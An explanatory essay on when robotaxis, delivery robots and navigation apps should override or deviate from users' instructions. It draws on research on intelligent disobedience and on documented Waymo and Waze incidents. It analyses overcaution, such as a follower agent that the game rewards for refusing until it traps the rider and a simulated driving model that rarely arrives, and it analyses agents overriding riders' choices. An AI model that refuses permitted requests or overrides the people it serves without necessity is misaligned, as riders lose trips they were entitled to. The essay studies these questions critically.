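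5. *Mediation* is deciding what to do about the conflict. The car could wait for the water to fall, take a dry road, or give up on the trip.

Separating the destination from the route helps a great deal. If a road to the pharmacy is flooded, there may be three others. An agent that confused the two would treat the flooded road as a reason not to go to the pharmacy at all.

Mirsky and Stone say the robot should try talking before it disobeys, if the conflict allows it, and they suggest measuring how often it settles conflicts that way. They don't count simple safety limits as intelligent disobedience, because a smart wheelchair that won't hit a wall and a car's automatic emergency brake don't reason about where the user wants to go.

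The scheme needs stricter rules before a commercial fleet could use it. Mirsky and Stone allow global objectives unrelated to safety, such as saving battery or collecting data. A flat battery is a fair reason to decline a trip, but an operator could list almost anything as a global objective, and the consistency check would then not distinguish an inconvenience to the company from a danger to the rider. Only objectives about preventing harm should be able to trigger a refusal on safety grounds.

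### Rejecting an order and changing a plan

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for a robot to accept an order. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, have a social role that obliges it to do the task for this person, and violate no norm by doing it. In the demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at an edge to walk forward. The robot refused and said there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that it was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked forward.

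The person could offer to catch the robot because it had given a specific reason for refusing. If a car says only that it can't continue, its rider doesn't know what to fix. Still, a car should be slower than this robot to accept a person's assurance, because the person offering to catch the robot can do so, while a rider who insists that the water is only ankle-deep is guessing.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, builds on Briggs and Scheutz by distinguishing command rejection from intelligent disobedience. Command rejection concerns whether to carry out one order, while intelligent disobedience also considers the plan that the order belongs to. In Mirsky's example, a handler asks a guide robot for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, so the robot proposes another route straight away. The car on the way to the pharmacy should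 likewise propose another route before it reaches the flood. Changing roads at the last junction might add three minutes, but if the car waits until the water's edge, it may have to reverse in the dark.

Mirsky also sorts disobedience by how much autonomy the agent has, on a scale adapted from the levels of vehicle automation. The flood examples below are illustrative and do not come from Mirsky.

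| Level | What disobedience amounts to | On the flooded road |
|---|---|---|
| L0: none | The machine can only seem to disobey, by failing or misreading an order | A frozen app keeps showing the old route |
| L1: support | It steps in with a correction, which the person can reject | A navigation app suggests the dry road |
| L2: occasional autonomy | It ignores an unsafe input | A car won't enter the water when told to continue |
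| L3: limited autonomy | It takes control from the person for a while | A car with a human driver steers itself away from the water |
| L4: full autonomy under constraints | It breaks one of its constraints | A robotaxi leaves its permitted area to escape the flood |
| L5: full autonomy | It rejects its whole mission | A fleet's software decides to stop carrying passengers |

A guide dog that refuses to cross is at L2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at L3. The level measures how much an agent takes upon itself, not whether it should. Even a robotaxi that drives itself may need only L2 disobedience to keep its rider out of the water. Mirsky writes that disobedience at L4 and above is uncommon in current systems, and recommends starting with cases where people and machine share all their objectives, the limits are clear and human designers keep ultimate control. A commercial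 robotaxi shares only some of its rider's objectives, because the company also has business objectives.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's problem as a two-player game. The *leader* (the handler) proposes an action, and the *follower* (the dog) obeys or disobeys. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Each action either reaches the goal, harms the leader, or does neither.

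The leader can tell which actions reach the goal, but can't tell harmful actions from merely unhelpful ones. The follower can tell all three classes apart. This reverses the off-switch game, where the human knew more than the robot about what would benefit the human. The leader's proposed action goes ahead only if the follower obeys. Otherwise nothing changes, and the leader can propose something else. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

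| Proposed action | Follower obeys (leader, follower) | Follower disobeys (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Harms the leader | −1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

With one step left, the follower should block harmful proposals and obey the rest. If an action reaches the goal, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys, giving the leader a payoff of 1 and the follower 0. If no action does, the leader can expect 0 whatever they propose. Hornig and Mirsky write at one point that the follower should disobey harmless but unhelpful actions, but the accompanying formula has the follower obey them. Under the written rule, a guide would refuse a harmless turn just because it didn't reach the destination. The payoffs support the formula, since the follower loses a point by disobeying such an action and nothing by obeying it.

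Over many steps, the follower can enter a *safety trap*, a set of situations from which no harmless action ever leads to the goal. It can then keep preventing harm while the leader never arrives. Suppose the car has driven onto a rise with deep water on both sides. Each time the rider asks to go on, the car refuses and, under these payoffs, scores another point. Delivering the rider to the pharmacy would have scored nothing, so the car, as the follower, prefers the trap even though the rider, as the leader, prefers the goal.

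Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can prevent this. When an action that reaches the goal is available, the leader can keep proposing it, and the follower loses a point for each refusal until it gives in. Reasoning backwards from the goal, they conclude that if the goal is reachable from the start, both sides will reach it in finite time if they play optimally. If it isn't reachable, the game began in a trap.

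This conclusion seems to require a leader who knows more than the one in the game. Two steps from the goal, the leader can't tell which actions are harmful, let alone which harmless action leads towards the goal and which into a trap. The follower has no reason to block the wrong turn, because it loses a point for blocking a harmless action and gets a high reward from the trap. A rider who doesn't know the district is in the same position as the leader at most junctions.

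Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, since it can then focus on safety without knowing where the leader is going. This advantage is doubtful for a vehicle, because an operator that scored its cars on hazards avoided, with no credit for delivering passengers, would reward them for staying parked somewhere safe.

The game also leaves out much of what a car can do. The follower can disobey only by staying put, not by taking another road, although Hornig and Mirsky mention alternative actions as a possible extension. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, but a stationary car can block an ambulance or sit in rising water. The follower also knows for certain which actions are harmful, which is a strong assumption given that robotaxis have misjudged both floodwater and construction zones. The hazards in the game never change, though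 Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real surroundings do, and that a faulty follower might obey a harmful order.

### Going around the hazard

*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested agents that can reroute when hazards move. The study simulated five drones, each with a destination and limited energy, on a 20-by-20 grid with ten hazard zones that could vanish and reappear elsewhere. Compliant drones ignored the zones. Nonadaptive drones stopped when they met one and waited for a new order. Adaptive drones made whichever safe move brought them closest to their destination, then planned again.

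Averaged over 100 runs at each setting, the adaptive drones reached 4 to 4.5 of their five destinations, the compliant drones 2 to 3, and the nonadaptive drones 2 to 2.5. Neither disobedient type, adaptive or nonadaptive, ever entered a hazard zone, so going around hazards was as safe as stopping and completed nearly twice as many trips. The nonadaptive drones did slightly worse than the compliant ones because a nonadaptive drone gave up on its destination whenever its next move would break the rule, while a compliant drone ignored the hazards, kept moving and sometimes still arrived.

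The adaptive drones changed only their routes. If a zone covered the destination itself, they could not enter it, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues gave them no alternative destination. The simulation also made the task easier, because the zones always left a gap, which ruled out safety traps, and every drone could detect a zone perfectly before entering it.

Another simulation suggests how often a cautious agent can fail to get passengers to their destination on time. *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on driving through a virtual city while handling passengers' requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions in 112 tasks, but it reached the destination in only 20% of the tasks where it was the only model driving and 9.4% of those where other models drove too. MIMO-V2.6-Pro also had no collisions, and it arrived in 40% and 62.5% of these tasks, respectively.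 GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 11.4 km/h, and the deadlines allowed little more time than the simulator's own driver needed, so it apparently ran out of time. It might have arrived eventually, so this isn't strictly a safety trap, but a passenger with a train to catch could still have missed it.

### Most alarms are false

Real agents have to act on detectors that make mistakes. Suppose that 1 trip in 1,000 meets a real hazard, and that a detector catches 99% of hazards but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe trips. In 100,000 trips, there are 100 hazards, of which it catches 99. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 trips. The chance that any given alarm is real is

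99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

A detector that is 99% accurate therefore raises about ten false alarms for each correct one, because hazards are rare. On a stormy night when 1 trip in 20 involves a hazard, 84% of the same detector's alarms are correct, so the car should consider the weather when deciding how seriously to treat an alarm.

These ten false alarms don't matter much if the response is mild. If slowing down for another look takes 20 seconds, they delay riders by a total of just over three minutes for each real hazard. If the agent instead asks a question that takes half a minute to answer, the total is five minutes. But if it substitutes another destination and each wrong substitution delays the rider by 40 minutes, as in the earlier pharmacy example, the total is nearly seven hours.

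Saving a life would justify seven hours of delay, so this calculation alone doesn't rule out substituting another destination. The stronger objection is that milder responses prevent the same harm. A car can remove the danger of drowning by stopping before the water or taking the bridge instead. Driving to a different pharmacy adds no further safety and requires guessing what the rider would accept. An alarm about the road can therefore justify slowing, warning, asking or, if the hazard is grave, taking another road. Changing the destination requires both strong evidence that the destination itself is dangerous or that the person urgently needs to be somewhere else, and a good reason for not letting them choose.

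A second check can provide much of that evidence. If a second detector has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will raise the alarm for 98 of the 100 hazards and only about 10 of the safe trips, so a joint alarm is correct about 91% of the time. Independence is hard to get, though, because a wet, shiny road can cause errors in both sensors at once. Checking again before warning the rider also reduces false warnings, which matters because people will learn to dismiss every warning if ten out of eleven are false.

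### Who bears the risk

The argument for overriding a rider has three premises: the instruction is likely to cause serious harm (the danger premise), the people it would harm have not knowingly accepted that harm (the consent premise), and nothing milder would prevent it (the necessity premise).

The argument is most convincing when the risk falls on others. Suppose a rider who is running late tells the car to go around a barrier and down a lane where a crew is repairing the road. This would plainly endanger the crew, and the rider can't accept that risk on their behalf. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue for the same reason that users should not be able to override such a refusal. But under the necessity premise, the car should only refuse the lane and find another road, since it doesn't need to change the destination to protect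 the crew.

Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override an agent's refusal to break the law, provided they understand the violation and accept liability. In one of their examples, a passenger trying to reach a hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. If the U-turn would also endanger other drivers, their classification gives conflicting answers about whether the passenger may override the refusal. The rule about danger to others should take precedence, because the passenger's acceptance of liability does not reduce that danger.

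Suppose the risk falls only on a competent adult. A rider asks to get out beside an unlit, icy footpath. The car warns about the ice, and the rider replies that they know the path and have good boots. The danger may be real, but the rider has accepted it, so the argument for overriding them fails and the car should let them out. Slavkovik and colleagues likewise hold that users should be able to override refusals meant to protect them. This is not quite consistent with their listing the guide dog among the cases where the human should have no choice, but the two positions fit together if acceptance has to be informed. A blind handler who doesn't know that a car is coming has not accepted the risk of being hit.

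An anti-paternalist could object that this still gives the machine too much power, since the operator's software decides whether a rider is informed and competent. The operator will probably hear more about one injury than about a thousand appointments missed because of overrides, so it has reason to override riders too readily. Disabled and elderly riders, whom others already tend to second-guess, would probably suffer most. The anti-paternalist could add that people who drive their own cars can visit dangerous places without anyone's approval, and that they shouldn't lose that freedom by buying a ride.

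In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thought that if someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them, pulling them back doesn't really violate their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible and not certain, he said they should be warned and not stopped, unless they are a child or in no state to judge. This reasoning justifies the guide dog, but it also means that most of the objection is right. An agent may act first when there is no time to speak, but otherwise it should give its reason and comply if the person insists.

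Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the person confirm their authority and accept liability before overriding the machine. On a touchscreen, though, a tap on "I accept" is poor evidence that the person understood the risk, and an operator could use the tap to escape blame for its own mistakes.

Driving into floodwater rarely puts only the rider at risk, because a stranded car may need a rescue crew, and the car belongs to someone else. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a taxi that refuses to go off-road because the trip would damage the car, though not harm the passenger, and they would allow an override only in an emergency. An operator can refuse to send its car into water for such reasons without claiming to know what is good for the rider. If the rider can get out somewhere safe, a refusal leaves them free to walk or call someone else. Taking them to a different destination for their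 own good removes that freedom, so it needs a much stronger justification.

Paternalism is mostly not an issue for delivery robots, because they carry no passengers. A robot delivering a book should turn back at a flooded street. If it is carrying insulin to someone who has run out, damage to the robot may be worth risking if it has a fair chance of getting through. But the insulin won't arrive if the robot stalls halfway, so sending a person by another road may be better.

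### The passenger who stops answering

The hardest case is a passenger who collapses on the way home and may need to go to a hospital instead. The passenger can't accept or refuse a change of destination, and the agent may have trouble telling whether they have collapsed or fallen asleep.

Passengers commonly fall asleep in robotaxis. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a Los Angeles rider, Ditto Kasendar, who dozed off on a six-minute Waymo trip and woke nearly an hour after it ended to find firefighters opening the door. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 such "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there. A fuller version of the story, TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, adds that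 only about 3% of these calls end with someone going to hospital. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack, which ties up crews who may be needed elsewhere.

On these figures, if cars took every passenger who stayed silent after staff tried the speakers and cabin cameras to a hospital, about 32 trips would be false alarms for each passenger who needed to go. Silence alone therefore doesn't satisfy the danger premise. The evidence is much stronger if a passenger complains of chest pain and then slumps over, or doesn't seem to be breathing on camera.

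With evidence like that, the consent premise also holds, because the passenger has not accepted any risk and most people would want treatment. Assuming that this passenger would want it too is still a guess, so if they wake and clearly ask to go home, the car should normally take them there.

The necessity premise depends on how quickly help can arrive. An ambulance crew can start treatment at the roadside, which a car can't do. If the car is three minutes from an emergency department and the ambulance is nine minutes away, driving there is probably better. If the times are reversed, the car should stop somewhere the crew can find it. The 911 dispatcher should make this choice, since a car that heads for the hospital on its own may be driving away from the ambulance. A remote assistant can give the car its new destination.

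TTNews reports that Waymo has a specialised team that works with emergency services during incidents, and that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives riders an emergency call button. Staying in the car can sometimes be faster than waiting for emergency services. Fortune (2025) reported that a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. Waymo's support staff noticed unusual activity, called her and alerted 911, but the car reached the hospital before emergency services reached her. She had already requested the hospital, so the car did not need to change its destination.

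Mirsky suggests that a vehicle might break the speed limit when a passenger is having a medical crisis. The argument for diverting to a hospital does not justify speeding, because pedestrians along the way have not agreed to the extra risk and a robotaxi, unlike an ambulance, has no siren to warn them.

### Telling the passenger why

If a car overrides an instruction, the passenger needs to know why, partly so they can object. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a refusal on safety grounds should come with a safety analysis, but a passenger needs a shorter explanation. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters too. But constant explanation would be tiresome, so the car also has to decide when to explain.

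*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated system that makes this decision. One language-model module turns a spoken request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks the passenger to confirm it. Another compares the request with what the car is doing and calls for an explanation only if the car is clearly acting against the request, or delaying it, for a safety reason. A third writes the explanation in one or two reassuring sentences, such as telling a passenger who asked to go faster that the car is braking for a traffic light.

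The system interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly. The one error was serious, because the system mistook a request to stop for a request for a more comfortable ride. The confirmation question lets the passenger catch this, but someone who urgently wants to get out shouldn't have to answer a question first. Braoui and colleagues evaluated the explanations only qualitatively. They found them most useful when the system delayed or overrode a request for safety reasons, and of little value for small changes of speed. They did not test changes of destination, which passengers would surely want explained.

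The explanations may also be wrong about the cause. A separate neural network drives the car, and the module that writes the explanation picks the most safety-relevant thing nearby, whether or not it influenced the driving. In one published example, the explanation is that the car is accelerating to merge with traffic, although the simulated road has a single lane in each direction and the car can't change lanes. When a car reroutes around a flooded road, the system should give the passenger the reason the route planner actually used, the new arrival time and a way to object. Braoui and colleagues' rule for when to speak also covers only safety, so a car that left its route for any other reason would give no explanation.

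## What has happened when vehicles and apps misjudged whether to change course?

An agent can misjudge this decision in two ways. In a *missed deviation*, it keeps to the planned trip when it should change it, like a car that drives into the flood on the way to the pharmacy. In an *unwarranted deviation*, it leaves the route or stops without good reason, like a car that turns back at a puddle. Making an agent more cautious usually reduces missed deviations but increases unwarranted ones. Most well-documented robotaxi cases involve Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States.

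### Floodwater in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The water washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". A better water sensor might therefore have made no difference. In Mirsky and Stone's terms, the car detected the conflict but responded to it wrongly. A car that slows down to reassess a road has to stop if it still can't tell whether the road is passable. This car also had little reason to continue, since it had no passenger to deliver.

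Waymo restricted where its cars could drive that same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was also working on "additional software safeguards", according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*. Until those were ready, the company was relying on refusing trips in advance rather than on the car responding correctly when it reached floodwater. Business Insider reported in May that Waymo had suspended service in six cities, including Atlanta and San Antonio. The suspensions probably kept some cars out of floodwater, but they also prevented trips on roads that would have been dry.

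Accounts of what happened next differ. Business Insider describes at least two flood incidents in May and says they prompted the recall, whereas the filing traces the recall to the April incident. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* says a software patch failed to fix the flooding problem, but the remedy in the filing limited where and when the cars could drive. If cars entered floodwater again in May, Waymo probably failed to anticipate the flood when setting those limits, which is a different fault from a car misjudging water it can detect.

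### Construction zones on the freeway

On April 11, 2026, one Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, and five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists all 13 events.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were returning to San Francisco in one of the Bay Area cars. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that they were about five minutes into a journey along Highway 101 when the car reached roadworks. It tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and someone shouted "Stop Waymo." Slade put the speed at 70 mph, according to The Washington Times (2026), and said he and his fiancée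 felt helpless because they couldn't get into the driver's seat and "No one was picking up." The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where a Waymo representative called. The couple took an Uber home. Waymo offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each.

In the filing, Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The first fault is a failure to change course when needed. A car with the second fault does change course for safety, but it moves from a lesser danger into a greater one. Training it to react more readily to hazards could make the second fault worse. It has to compare the danger it is leaving with the danger it is entering, and a lane closed for construction may have people standing in it.

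Waymo had already restricted freeway driving when it began updating the software on June 16. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway rides on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a later recall notice reporting at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction. On November 11 the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following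 series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the DMV's reasons included three cars that entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another that tried to pass a blockade of highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had not finished a remedy for that problem and said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes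 the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

Two failed fixes in six months suggest that recognising roadworks at freeway speed is hard, but cars could receive notice of some closures in advance. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told KGO that agencies doing highway construction feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. If a planned closure were in the data at booking, the car could avoid the freeway, and the rider would see the longer trip before accepting it. The data won't help when a crew forgets to update it, so the car still needs to be able to interpret cones.

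Temporary closures cause trouble at low speed as well. On September 20, 2026, a Waymo drove into a Denver farmers market about 20 minutes before it opened. TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) says organisers had moved the barricades aside to let vendors in, and the car followed their vehicles. Waymo said the car was already heading for an address on that street when the setup began, and that the car recognised the situation and manoeuvred out. The market's staff remembered trying to stop the car and clear its path. Both accounts could be true, and both say nobody was hurt. A human driver would probably have asked someone there whether the street was open.

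### Drivers who followed an app

Long before robotaxis, navigation devices sometimes failed to change course when they should have. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected 158 detailed news reports of separate catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices and apps. They coded each report for what happened and what part the technology played. Missing information about the road itself, such as its surface or width, contributed to more than 24% of the incidents. For example, a device might send an ordinary car down a track that only an off-road vehicle could manage because its map didn't distinguish the track from other roads. The percentage is a share of incidents that reached the news, so it doesn't measure how often navigation advice goes wrong.

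In September 2022, Philip Paxson died after driving off a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, that had partly collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google the following year, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge and that local people had told the company about the collapse. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. A driver can normally overrule bad directions, but only if something on the road reveals the error in time, and Paxson was driving on a dark, wet night toward a bridge with no barriers across it.

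Apps can also misjudge a road they have mapped correctly. During the wildfires around Los Angeles in December 2017, police asked drivers not to rely on navigation apps, because the apps were steering them onto streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. The software rated those streets as fast because they had little traffic. An empty road is normally a good reason to change route, but the apps had no information about why these streets were empty. The deviation made the trip more dangerous, as it did for the robotaxi that avoids a small freeway hazard by entering a construction zone.

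### Cars that went astray

In December 2024, Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant, asked a Waymo to take him to the Phoenix airport, but it drove in circles around a parking lot. Lake reports in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* that Johns counted eight circuits and nearly missed his flight. A support agent suggested over the car's speakers that there was a "routing issue". The agent couldn't control the car but was trying to get it to pull over, and told Johns to use the app as well. The problem took five to seven minutes to sort out.

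The passenger suspected that the agent was a bot because it avoided his questions, but human agents often follow scripts too, so this is weak evidence. He said that Waymo refunded the fare afterwards but never contacted him, while Waymo told CNN that it had left a voicemail. Neither account explains why the car circled, and "routing issue" describes the symptom more than the cause.

Becky Levin Navarro's ride in Austin in April 2025 is harder to reconstruct. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Woman and friends trapped in driverless car, TikTok video shows. Waymo responds* gives her account. She and her friends asked for Deep Eddy Cabaret, a bar on the city's west side. The car reached the bar but kept going towards downtown, turned back, and stopped under an expressway bridge while other drivers honked. The group sat there for about five minutes, unable to get out, and she said the doors unlocked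 only after she told support they were filming for TikTok.

Waymo said that someone in the group had pressed "Pull over", that the car stopped beside a road with a sidewalk, and that the riders could have left at any time by pulling the door handle twice, without support staff unlocking anything. Both sides may be describing what they saw, because a passenger who pulls the handle once and feels it resist could easily conclude that the door is locked. If so, the door worked but the instructions for opening it were inadequate. Waymo explained the stop under the bridge but not why the car had driven past the bar in the first place, which was the deviation the riders complained about.

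In July 2025, a Waymo taking Darren Findling to the Moscone Center drove into a garage full of other Waymos. KGO reporter Tim Johns says that a Waymo representative overrode the car and got it back on course but couldn't tell Findling why it had gone there. Waymo later said that the car had entered the garage because it had calculated that this was the quickest route. On that account, the car was still heading for the convention but had chosen an absurd route, probably because something in its map or travel times made the garage look like a shortcut.

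Comparing the trip with its planned route would not have caught this error, but Findling noticed it at once. He couldn't correct the car himself, though he could reach someone who could, and the override makes this the best recovery of the three.

A car in Santa Monica apparently did worse in August 2026, when it took a wrong route and its passengers, unable to override it, got out in the street, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database and includes no statement from the company, so it is much weaker evidence than the other cases.

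### The ride that stopped for a protest

The stop that left Sam Schwartz and his wife three-tenths of a mile from their San Francisco hotel in May 2026 is different because Waymo had a reason for it. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people damaged at least six Waymos and set at least three on fire. The company then paused service there and limited it in San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix before a national day of protest, according to Geek News Central (2025), citing press reports. It is sensible to keep passengers away from a crowd that has burned several cars.

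The two explanations Schwartz received don't quite match. In Business Insider's account, a support agent told him on the phone that a "huge blockage" was preventing the car from reaching the hotel, and that he could request another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". The Waymo spokesperson later blamed a planned protest but did not say which one. That protest may not have started when the agent described a blockage. If the street was clear, the agent gave Schwartz a false reason, and he had no way of knowing that another driver might easily reach his hotel.

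Waymo may well have been right to avoid the area, but it should not have enforced the restriction by stopping a car that already had passengers in it without finding them another way to finish the trip. If the restriction was in force when Schwartz booked, the app should have told him. If it came in later, the car could have offered a drop-off point on the edge of the area, and staff could have ordered another car for a passenger who has trouble walking. Waymo was at least honest about what it could do when it sent him to a competitor.

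Stopping can also cause trouble for people outside the car. Fortune reported that when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymos froze mid-ride across the city and disrupted traffic. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stopping is the cautious choice for one car at a dark junction, but when many cars do it at once, they block traffic. Waymo tells riders to stay in the car with their seat belts fastened if a trip stops unexpectedly, because the car may only need a moment to work out how to proceed. That is good advice for a short pause, but it is less helpful when traffic lights are out across the city.

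### Waze and "dangerous areas"

People have disputed whether navigation apps such as Google's Waze should steer drivers away from areas judged dangerous. In October 2015, Regina Múrmura and her husband were using Waze to reach Avenida Quintino Bocaiúva, a seafront road in Niterói, near Rio de Janeiro. The app led them to Rua Quintino Bocaiúva, a street of almost the same name in a favela, where gunmen shot at the car and killed her. The company said at the time that it was hard to keep drivers out of a dangerous neighbourhood if they had selected it as their destination, and that people who live in such places need to get home. Before the 2016 Olympics, the company introduced alerts for high-crime areas in Rio.

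In Israel, Waze has a default setting that avoids areas it marks as dangerous or forbidden to Israelis, mostly in the occupied West Bank. In February 2016, two Israeli soldiers using the app drove into the Qalandiya refugee camp. A crowd attacked their vehicle, and a young Palestinian man died in the fighting when the army went in to rescue them. The soldiers blamed the app. Waze replied that they had switched the setting off and that the driver had left the suggested route.

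The safety case for avoiding such areas is that visitors may not know about dangers that locals avoid, and so have not accepted the risk. Going around may add only a few minutes. Waze would also say that its users want this, since few people on holiday would choose to save six minutes by driving through a street controlled by an armed gang.

Critics reply that the warning marks a whole neighbourhood, most of whose residents have nothing to do with crime. Fewer people visit, shops lose trade, and drivers who see the alert may refuse to take residents home. The data can also be unfair, because recorded crime depends partly on where police patrol and who reports. When Microsoft patented a method of routing pedestrians around high-crime areas in 2012, the press nicknamed it the "avoid ghetto" feature. In the West Bank, critics also question whose safety the apps protect. The Palestinian digital-rights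 group 7amleh argued in *Mapping Segregation* (2018) that Google Maps served Israeli drivers while leaving out the checkpoints and road restrictions that Palestinians face. A setting that combines "dangerous" with "forbidden to Israelis" also presents a legal restriction on Israelis as a description of the places where Palestinians live.

The size of the risk matters more than either side usually admits. Suppose that crossing a marked area raises the chance of a robbery from 1 in a million trips to 5 in a million, and that going around adds six minutes. A million detours then prevent four robberies and take 100,000 hours, or 25,000 hours per robbery prevented. The detour is hardly worth it, even though the area is five times as dangerous as its surroundings. If the risk in another area is 1 in 10,000, the same million detours prevent 99 robberies, at about 1,000 hours each, and most people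 would probably go around. If an app labels both areas "high crime", the driver can't tell them apart.

The couple in Niterói never meant to go to the favela, so the app could have taken a few seconds to ask which of the two streets they wanted. That would have been a more direct remedy than marking areas. A specific warning can then help people passing through, as long as they can dismiss it and the app never refuses an address because of its neighbourhood. This helps protect visitors without cutting off residents, although the label still carries a stigma.

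The dispute is sharper with robotaxis because a driver can ignore an app's advice, but a robotaxi operator that avoids a district decides for everyone. A San Francisco rider whose Waymo was blocked by people harassing her told KQED that the company could encourage its cars to avoid the Tenderloin, a poor district in the city centre. Such a rule might have spared her a few frightening minutes, but if it covered pickups as well as through traffic, people in the Tenderloin would lose the service.

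### Robots, drones and parcels

Delivery cases get less attention, perhaps because they make less dramatic videos than cases with trapped passengers. In September 2022, a Serve Robotics sidewalk robot crossed a police cordon outside Hollywood High School in Los Angeles, where officers were responding to a report of a shooting that turned out to be false. The robot paused at the tape until a bystander lifted the tape. Serve said that a human supervisor, not the software, had decided to continue. A person watching through the robot's camera may not be able to tell whether an officer or a helpful passer-by is waving it through, so human supervision doesn't guarantee a better decision.

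That same month, a drone from Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, made what Wing called a precautionary landing near Brisbane, Australia, and came down on power lines. About 2,000 customers lost electricity. Giving up on a delivery is the right response to many faults in the air, but the drone then has to land somewhere nobody requested, and the people below have no say in where.

Leaving a parcel at another address is an everyday substitution, and it shows how an operator can make substitutions acceptable. In 2012, the British regulator Ofcom allowed Royal Mail to leave undeliverable parcels with neighbours across the country, after a trial in which about nine in ten people whose parcels were left with a neighbour were satisfied. Royal Mail leaves a card saying where the parcel is, and households can opt out with a sticker. The recipient knows where the item went, has only a few steps to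 walk, and can forbid the practice in advance, none of which was true for Findling when his car turned into the garage.

### What the videos can't show about rates

By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly. From 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, it drove 61.5 million miles in the state, 32.3 million of them with passengers. With so many trips, a few videos are consistent with very different error rates. If 1 trip in 100,000 went to the wrong place, California would have about 10 such trips a month. At 1 in 10,000, it would have about 100. Either rate could produce one viral video a month, because most riders who lose ten minutes complain only to support or not at all.

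Waymo's filing for the construction-zone recall gives some idea of what the videos miss. It lists 13 events, while the news reports rely heavily on one ride, Slade's. A useful error rate would divide those 13 events by the number of times a car came to a closed freeway lane, which the filing doesn't give. Dividing by all trips wouldn't be useful, because most trips never meet a closed lane. Seven events in one day also suggest a shared cause, and errors with a shared cause are harder to predict from an average than independent ones.

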